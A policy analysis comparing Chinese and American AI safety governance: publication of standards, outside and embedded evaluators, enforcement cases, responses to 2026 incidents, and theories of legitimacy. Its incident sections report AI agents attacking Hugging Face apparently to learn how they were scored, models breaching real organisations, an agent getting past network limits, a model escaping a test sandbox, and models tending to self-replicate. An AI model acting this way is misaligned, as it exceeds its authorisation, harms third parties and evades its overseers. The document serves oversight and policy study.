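In China, the state decides when outsiders can read a standard. CSET still could not find the two companion standards to GB/T 45654 months after China issued them, and it calls the recent delays in publication a step backward in transparency. Until a final text appears, outsiders have only the draft, which the drafters can still change. For example, TC260 added a supply-chain security assessment to its 2024 safety document after the first draft.

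The late texts also make it harder to settle CSET's doubt about whether companies will follow the standards, because outsiders can't check compliance with a clause they haven't read.

### What the CAC sees and what it publishes

The CAC sees the safety assessment of Lantern, the example chatbot, and can ask the start-up for more information. Third-party evaluators may also test the chatbot against GB/T 45654, but the Interim Measures do not require anyone to publish the results.

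A member of the public can learn from the CAC's notices that the regulator accepted Lantern, but not whether the service scored 90% or 99% on the test of its answers, whether the CAC rejected an earlier application, or whether officials asked about anything more dangerous than the 31 listed risks. The notices don't include the assessment reports.

Some secrecy is reasonable to protect the test questions and companies' trade secrets. But the CAC could publish scores and an annual count of refusals without revealing either, and with little harm to companies.

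The CAC's view is also limited, because the company writes the assessment and the bank of test questions, and officials see more only if they ask. Outsiders don't know how often officials ask, so they can say only that the regulator may see what the public cannot. China relies on developers' duties, standards, security assessments and outside testing. According to CNA, it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

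Chinese developers could publish their own test results, but only three of the thirteen in Concordia AI's survey had done so. The survey counted only published results, so the other ten may have run tests and kept the results private, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes the same uncertainty about DeepSeek V3.2, released with open weights in December 2025. The documentation did not mention any pre-release safety tests, and outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped them or just not reported them. Transformer thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But a company can't withdraw open weights, so evidence of testing would be most useful before they are released, and the filing test would not supply it.

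### What American developers choose to show

The public can usually learn far more about catastrophic risk from an American system card than from a Chinese filing. Some disclosures are embarrassing, such as OpenAI's admission that its monitor missed most of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. But the reader sees only the tests that the company ran and decided to report.

Independent indexes try to measure how much companies disclose. In a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked companies who had tested their models before release. For its o3 model, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company said it preferred not to identify its testers, so readers cannot judge whether they were competent or independent. In the index's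 December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies received a grade above C+.

A grade like this helps readers compare companies by what they have published and what they say they do. It cannot show whether a company followed its framework on a particular day. A company could also improve its grade by writing better documents without changing how it trains its models.

A developer can appear to disclose information while saying too little to be useful. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index, gave OpenAI a score of zero on explaining how it acquired its training data. OpenAI had published one sentence mentioning public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and its own trainers. That sentence doesn't help someone find out whether the data included a manual on nerve agents.

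### What outside testers get

Companies give some testers access that the public doesn't have. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside testing can find flaws that the developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws couldn't be exploited, but it then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents and succeeded in about half its attempts.

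The version tested through early access may differ from the one released. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The most independent tester therefore had no evidence that the released safeguards worked.

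Even with more access, an evaluator could confirm that a company ran the test it had promised without being able to tell whether the model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

### Evidence that only the reviewer can see

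METR tests models and has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk. For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Early in 2026 it also ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every outside review should include such a statement, because readers can't judge what is missing without one.

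The number of redactions in a report is a poor guide to how much important evidence is missing, partly because a company does not have to redact evidence it never included. Anthropic made five redactions in its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw the redacted passages and concluded that publishing them would have downsides for Anthropic without significantly helping the public understand the risk. Another Anthropic report, on automated research, had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

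The hidden material became important in November, after METR had studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and used staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

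Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the speed of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the acceleration had reached a doubling. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at only 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, so a reader with only the system card would have thought the company was further from its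 threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is a real safety concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to decide between Cotra's reading and a more favourable one on the question that determines Anthropic's duties under its policy. McCandlish promised an analysis from the company of where it stands against that policy.

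### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could follow a model through training and ask staff to explain their decisions, rather than test a nearly finished product.

The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI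 denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms closer to its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

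Anthropic plans three levels of access:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
3. They have access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that also tested Astra, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access afterwards. Starting a new partner with limited access is understandable, but an evaluator that needs approval to publish can't give the public an independent check.

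The choice of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, raises a different problem. Faculty may do honest work, but its parent company has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

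METR's November report on the speed of progress did not come from this programme. McCandlish says the work began well before the pledge and is separate from it.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms.

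| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
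| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful subjects, especially for loss of control. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The programme will therefore not show whether OpenAI complied with its Preparedness Framework.

The assessors can't use OpenAI's internal Slack. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and is not on an approved list. An employee who has noticed a skipped test may therefore hesitate to mention it. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

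If an employee tells Apollo about a problem in an approved conversation, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

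OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A pilot can reasonably be limited, but a short study with approved contacts is far from what Sam Altman promised in September, and OpenAI alone can decide whether to go further.

### Giving checkers a legal position

All of these arrangements depend on the developer inviting an outsider to check its work. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor. Two California bills addressed who is fit to do this work. In its original 2025 form, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report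 their misconduct.

SB 813 would give developers a reason to seek a check, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so its value would depend on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers. AB 1405 is more modest. Its register would help people find out which auditors are checking AI companies and whether anyone has complained about those auditors, but it wouldn't ensure that the auditors are competent.

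Reuters reported that, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed three conditions for embedded work: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A legislature could write these into an audit law without deciding how safe a model must be.

### Repeating the test

Outsiders can repeat part of the Chinese test even though filings are secret. GB/T 45654 gives the pass marks, so a university group could write its own 2,000 questions, put 1,000 of them to Lantern and count the unacceptable answers. The result would not prove that the original assessment was wrong, because the questions would differ and the start-up might have updated the model. But a score of 70% would call for an explanation from the CAC.

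Open weights make independent testing easier still. In Reuters' *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, Chinese developers defend open models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify them. An outsider can remove such a model's refusals and measure what it can do, which is the most important test for weapons risk. Outsiders would need the developer's permission to do this with a closed American model.

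Access to a model's weights or to a public chatbot doesn't help an outsider check rules about how a company works. The weights don't show whether the developer sampled its training data before collecting it or ran its safety tests before staff began using the model. An outsider needs internal records and people to interview to check those rules.

### Which view is more useful

The CAC has a legal right to demand some of those records, while METR had to negotiate for access. For catastrophic risk, though, the American arrangement currently produces better public evidence. If the CAC's reviewers examine a model's ability to help with weapons, outsiders cannot confirm that they did it well. Under the American arrangement, outsiders learned that a jailbreak worked, that testing of the final safeguards was incomplete and that Anthropic may have crossed one of its own thresholds.

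That advantage depends on companies continuing to cooperate. A developer that expects a bad result can narrow the next assessment, choose a friendlier evaluator or redact the evidence. In Europe, the AI Office can partly remedy this by ordering its own evaluation of a model. It could use that power to give independent experts access that the developer cannot withdraw, and it could publish what they were unable to examine.

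## Acting when a rule is broken or a model causes harm

The CAC often punishes AI companies, but its published cases from 2025 and 2026 concern content, labels and data. American developers had more dangerous failures in 2026, when their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies then paused some of their work, though no regulator had ordered them to.

### What the CAC can do

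The Interim Measures contain few penalties of their own. Under Article 21, officials apply the penalties in higher laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws have no penalty for a violation, the regulator can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service.

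The provider is supposed to act before officials do. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

The Cybersecurity Law allows larger fines. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that an amendment in force since 1 January 2026 raised the maximum for serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.49 million. This is close to the maximum in the American state laws and far below the European one.

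The amendment also added an article on AI. But AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, points out that the article is in the law's chapter on state support and creates no new duties for developers. The CAC therefore cannot use the higher fine against a company just because its model could help someone make a pathogen. It would have to show that the company had broken some other duty.

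A fine of 10 million yuan is small for a company the size of ByteDance. Suspending a service is a stronger threat because it cuts off all users at once, and removing it from app stores cuts off most new ones. Neither measure affects weights that people have already downloaded, or a model that a company uses only in-house.

### Chinese cases, by the rule broken

The clearest series of cases concerns missing labels. The labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and by 25 November the CAC had issued warnings and correction orders and had apps removed from stores, according to *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation. In February 2026 the CAC closed several more investigations and publicised them as examples, according to another entry, *Cyberspace Administration published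 batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*.

The CAC then turned to ByteDance, saying on 28 April that the video editor CapCut, the virtual-character app Catbox and the image and video service Dreamina had failed to label AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that officials summoned the operators. According to *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (GMT8 Press, 2026), they also issued warnings and ordered corrections, citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labelling Measures.

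Two days later the CAC announced a campaign against harmful content and poor data security in AI applications, and it published the first results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (the company behind MiniMax) as involved, but the CAC did not necessarily punish them. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automated summary from September, says the authorities removed or penalised over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals differ from those a law firm reported in July, probably because they cover a different phase or campaign.

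Market regulators and courts handle commercial deception, and the sums are small:

- The State Administration for Market Regulation fined one company 62,692.70 yuan, about $9,000, for passing off its own service as an official Chinese ChatGPT. Another company paid 30,000 yuan over an unauthorised website selling DeepSeek installations, according to sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*.
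- A Hangzhou court ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements. Jiang (2026), in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, says that many regard it as China's first unfair-competition case over AI-generated content.
- Beijing's market regulator dealt with a case of forged images of well-known people in advertising, as Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes.

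None of these cases concerned weapons uplift, AI-led cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest official action came in early 2026, when the authorities limited where state bodies could use the agent OpenClaw but did not penalise its developer. Zhang and colleagues quote a CNCERT warning that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data, which would be a small loss of control.

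The gap exists partly because no binding Chinese rule limits dangerous capabilities. The Interim Measures contain a general ban on endangering national security, but the CAC did not use it in the cases above.

Chinese authorities can act much more harshly when the law allows it and they care enough. CMS's *China regulatory update* reports that in April 2026 the market regulator fined seven e-commerce platforms 3.6 billion yuan over food safety. The average fine, about 514 million yuan, was more than 50 times the highest fine under the Cybersecurity Law. Ten days later, the planning agency blocked a foreign takeover of the AI start-up Manus. Developers should therefore not take the small AI fines as evidence that the state would be lenient after a disaster.

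### The emergency guide of September 2025

TC260 published an emergency response guide for generative AI on 22 September 2025. It is one of the committee's advisory practice guides. TC260 wrote it to support the Interim Measures, and it is meant for both service providers and the departments that respond to incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* sets out its four phases:

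1. **Preparedness.** The provider writes plans for each type and level of incident, sets up a response team, trains staff and runs drills. It also maintains keyword libraries and a record of known security risks.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It collects and analyses data on how the service is running and sets up automatic alerts.
3. **Response.** It assesses the incident, activates a plan, investigates and contains the damage, then restores and tests the service.
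4. **Review and improvement.** It examines what went wrong, runs further simulations and updates its plans.

The guide takes its ten incident categories from an older cybersecurity standard but deals mainly with harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. A provider grades an incident by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1 is the most serious, and AI Safety in China gives the example of large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

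If Lantern, the start-up's chatbot from the filing example, leaked the sensitive personal data of a great many users, this would be a Level 2 incident. The start-up should report it immediately, as the guide asks for any incident that is Level 3 or more severe. It might have to suspend the chatbot while it found the leak, and afterwards it should audit its own response. The advice is sensible, and following it would be close to what a bank would do after a data breach.

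The guide is much less useful if an AI agent attacks another company. Its cyberattack category gives examples of attacks on an AI service, such as tampering with the model, and its content category includes a model that shares hacking techniques. An agent that carries out its own attack fits neither description well, though officials could still grade the incident by the damage. As AI Safety in China notes, the guide mentions neither loss of control nor dangerous misuse other than cyberattacks. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the guide slightly too narrowly in its headline, since the guide also covers data and network security, but content is a large part of it.

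For a more serious emergency, Zhang and colleagues suggest having companies that rent out computing power watch for a runaway model copying itself and cut off the hardware it needs. The existing guide assumes that the provider can suspend its own service, but it may be unable to after a loss of control. Preparing the companies that own the hardware would give the state a second way to stop the model.

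### How American developers responded in 2026

The American incidents test company rules better because the developers' own models caused them. The main dates come from OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident, Anadolu Agency's account of Anthropic's disclosure in July, and a September Press Trust of India report.

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
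| What happened | Agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Three models breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests | An agent in a training run got past network limits on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot |
| First public disclosure | Hugging Face, 16 July | Anthropic, 30 July | OpenAI, by 25 September |
| What the company stopped | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training for several weeks | The training run, then other work with tools on its most capable models |

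Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly in July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

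Safeguards on leading American models also made the investigation harder. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, because these safeguards kept the American models from helping. Before an emergency, a developer that restricts its models' cyber abilities should set up a quick way to give verified victims access to them.

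Anthropic took longer to disclose its breaches. The earliest dated from April, so the public did not hear of it for at least three months. Anthropic may have detected the breaches late rather than reported them slowly, but either would be a weakness in a company that relies on its own monitoring. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

News agencies gave different reasons for OpenAI's wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. The pause covered training, testing and use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had enough additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself would decide when to restart.

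Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### What governments did about it

Governments mostly opened inquiries. At the end of September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure could not have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the breach in September.

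An inquiry can obtain documents from a company, but it does not stop a training run. The White House had no binding power to stop one either. Mills describes a June executive order that asks developers to share certain models with the government up to 30 days before a wider release, but developers can decline. The European Commission can restrict a model, but its enforcement powers took effect only about three weeks after the attack.

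The break-in injured nobody, so it may not have been a reportable incident under California's SB 53. Ordinary laws on computer crime and damages might still apply, but they mainly take effect after the harm. Prosecutors would also have to decide who had the necessary intent when nobody told the agents to attack.

### Kimi K3

Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, reported on 6 August that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, had escaped a testing sandbox developed by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. News reports often misattribute the escape to tests by the institute. The model reached information outside the test environment. Frontier Security warned that other models with similar access could probably do the same, and that attackers could use Kimi K3 because its weights are public.

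The institute's own published finding was about the model's capabilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the institute and its American counterpart released on 23 July, compared Kimi K3 with other models on two kinds of task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 |
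|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws, average score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, against a simulated company that did not defend itself. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but did not need to do this for Kimi K3 because its safeguards did not block the offensive tasks. A weaker model that helps anyone who asks may be more useful to an ordinary criminal than a stronger one behind several safeguards.

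Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the escape, and no Chinese authority appears to have announced an investigation. Wang Lihong's warning on 1 September about models that get around sandboxes is the closest thing to an official response. But as reported by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the warning does not mention Moonshot and fits the OpenAI attack at least as well. On 29 October, AI Safety in China ran a headline saying that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Any such change would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

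Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It voluntarily delayed publishing the weights, which is irreversible, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after release. Z.ai has not published a safety framework, so outsiders cannot check what it had promised to do before releasing the weights.

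### Did the companies' own enforcement work?

The pauses are evidence in favour of company rules. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release while racing Anthropic and Google, though no regulator had forced it to. It also let METR and Redwood investigate an attack that embarrassed it. These decisions count against the view that companies never put safety before profit.

But most of the pauses began after a model had got into systems without permission. The clearest exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release because of a test result. OpenAI also restricted Astra in early August, before that model had caused any known harm, although the company had by then been through the Hugging Face attack. The record suggests that these companies can stop quickly once they are frightened, but that their rules did not make them stop soon enough.

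OpenAI seems to have learned something from the July attack. It took a week after that attack to recognise its own agents. In September it disclosed the new incident within five days, and it had already stopped the training run. But an agent still got past the controls that OpenAI had spent August strengthening.

Reacting to incidents may work better for some dangers than for others. Cyberattacks tend to produce small incidents before large ones, so a developer that responds well to each may avoid the worst. Biological weapons may give no such warning, because the first person to get real help from a model could kill thousands of people. In that case, a company that waits for an incident before taking its own rules seriously would be too late.

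Punishing every incident heavily would give companies a reason not to look for problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that seek the cause rather than someone to blame, and they note that reporting an incident under the European code is not an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator could be lenient when a company reports an incident promptly and fully, and save its heaviest penalties for concealment. It could also require the company to show an outside body what it has fixed before restarting the work.

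### How to read China's silence

Chinese developers have not disclosed anything like the American breaches. The public record does not show whether no incidents occurred, incidents went unnoticed, or companies reported them privately to the state.

China plausibly had fewer incidents. In the British and American tests, Chinese models were well behind the leading American ones at cyberattacks, so fewer of them could break into a real company by accident. But the models can still cause harm. In a Shanghai AI Laboratory study described by AI Safety in China, more than half of 21 language models showed a tendency to copy themselves without permission in scenarios designed to encourage this.

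Incidents will probably also stay hidden. The emergency guide tells companies to report serious incidents to regulators, not to the public. The CAC is willing to name large companies that fail to label videos, but a containment failure would be more sensitive, and officials might well treat it as a matter of national security. In the one widely reported case, an American firm made the finding, and the Chinese developer gave Reuters no comment.

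China's silence should therefore not count as evidence of safety, just as the American companies should get no credit for breaches they have not disclosed. Nor is China's silence evidence of a cover-up. American developers look worse partly because they, their victims and outside investigators published so much.

China does have one good example of stopping companies before anything went wrong. In 2023, Chinese developers held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, then released several major products after the rules took effect that August. The whole industry waited, which no American developer could have achieved by pausing alone. But the delay applied only to public launches, so the developers could keep training their models.

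## Judging who has the right to write the rules

The CAC could make a whole industry wait in 2023 because the Chinese state has power over every developer in the country. OpenAI could pause its training in 2026 because it controls its own models. Neither fact gives the CAC or OpenAI the right to decide how much danger other people should live with. Political theorists call that right legitimacy.

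### Three tests

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, took two tests from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Binding decisions pass the input test if they come from the preferences of the people they bind, and the output test if they serve those people's common interest. A government can fail the output test by solving too few problems or by abusing its power, so Scharpf counts individual rights, independent courts and officials' accountability to voters as part of it.

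In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added a test for what happens between the demand for a rule and its result. She called it throughput, extending a term from David Easton's systems theory. It covers whether rule-makers work efficiently, answer for their decisions, give citizens access to information and consult the groups concerned.

The tests do not carry equal weight. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that good results can make up for the public having little say, and vice versa, but that good procedure cannot make up for the lack of either. Bad procedure can still do damage. The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracts, and the scandal overshadowed its achievements.

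Although Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about governments, their tests also apply to a company's safety framework. Outsiders don't need a vote on the rules a club or professional association writes for itself, but a safety framework that fails could kill people who never bought the company's product or agreed to its terms. The choice of how much risk to take is therefore a public decision, even when a company makes it.

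### Who drafted the Chinese standard

TC260 names 41 organisations as drafters of GB/T 45654, the standard behind the filing test. Eight are universities and 23 are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The other ten are state institutes and research centres, including one that belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. None of the 41 is a consumer association, trade union or other group that speaks for the public.

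People outside this circle could read a draft in May 2024, well before the final text. The drafters later added much more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. Public comments may have prompted this, but the preface credits only the drafters. The CAC also narrowed the filing duty between its 2023 draft and the final Measures, so Chinese drafts can change in substance before they become final. Still, officials who never face a competitive election can ignore comments with few consequences for themselves.

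According to Sheehan and Singer, the related Safety Governance Framework draws on broad expertise. Its second version acknowledges help from leading laboratories, universities, companies and technical bodies close to the government, and they describe it as the work of a coalition of regulators, academics and businesses. Zhu similarly describes Chinese AI standardisation as a "community of practice", neither wholly top-down nor wholly bottom-up.

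Specialists, not just a few censors, help write China's rules. China does better on throughput than a company that writes its framework in-house because it consults more specialists. It does much worse on input, because specialists can tell a regulator how to measure a danger but have no mandate to say which dangers the public cares about most. The Party decides that through regulators such as the CAC, which guided the work on the Framework.

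### Dissent as a safety risk

The order of the 31 risks reflects the Party's priorities. Incitement to subvert state power comes first, followed by harm to national security and the "national image", then separatism. Risks to people's health and privacy come much further down.

In 2025, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined a set of sample test questions. The questions are not part of the standard, but one of the main bodies behind it helped write them, and the sellers marketed them as a supplement to it. The questions test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that democratisation in Taiwan undermines national unity, and that academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism or extremism.

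The group then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's named some, but also recommended official initiatives. The answers fit the sample questions, although the group tested only three chatbots with a handful of questions and reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider.

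The China Media Project therefore warns Western researchers against assuming that China shares their idea of AI safety. Singer had called the December 2024 safety commitments evidence of "a surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. The group replies that ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to GB/T 45654, so their understanding of "safety" is probably close to the definition in that standard, which puts political security first.

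That inference goes a little too far, because a company that needs the CAC to accept its chatbot will help write a content test whatever it believes about bioweapons, and it can care about both. Sheehan and Singer themselves expect political content to remain the first concern of China's binding rules. They differ from the China Media Project in how much weight they give the newer official interest in weapons and loss of control.

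The political questions harm legitimacy more than the missing seats on the drafting committee do. The test that developers must pass includes a rule that protects the public by stopping chatbots from leaking medical records, but it also includes one that stops them from discussing human rights, and developers cannot choose to comply with only one. The human rights rule mostly protects officials from the public, which is the abuse of power that Scharpf's output test is meant to catch.

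### Who agreed to the companies' level of risk?

Nobody voted for the thresholds in a company framework either. The company that sets them profits from releasing a model, while the whole population shares the risk of a catastrophe.

Often the public cannot find out how large a risk the company has accepted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company defines its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company states none, but outsiders then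 have nothing definite to object to.

Commercial pressure makes this worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against their competitors' risk, and that seven of the twelve gave internal auditors no role in their frameworks. The scores predate the 2026 revisions and assess the written frameworks rather than the companies' conduct.

The 2025 paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that industry alone cannot set risk tolerances, because institutions and countries differ so much in how much risk they can bear. It cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. These are the views of experts, not the public, but many experts evidently don't think that a developer's knowledge of the technology entitles it to decide.

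Companies have tried to answer with better procedures. Anthropic, for example, gives its board and a separate trust a role in some decisions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, doubts that this can be enough. His main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and gives reasons. He argues that such a body can make those decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to make them. Schmidt's point about throughput leads to the same conclusion.

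### The case for letting companies write

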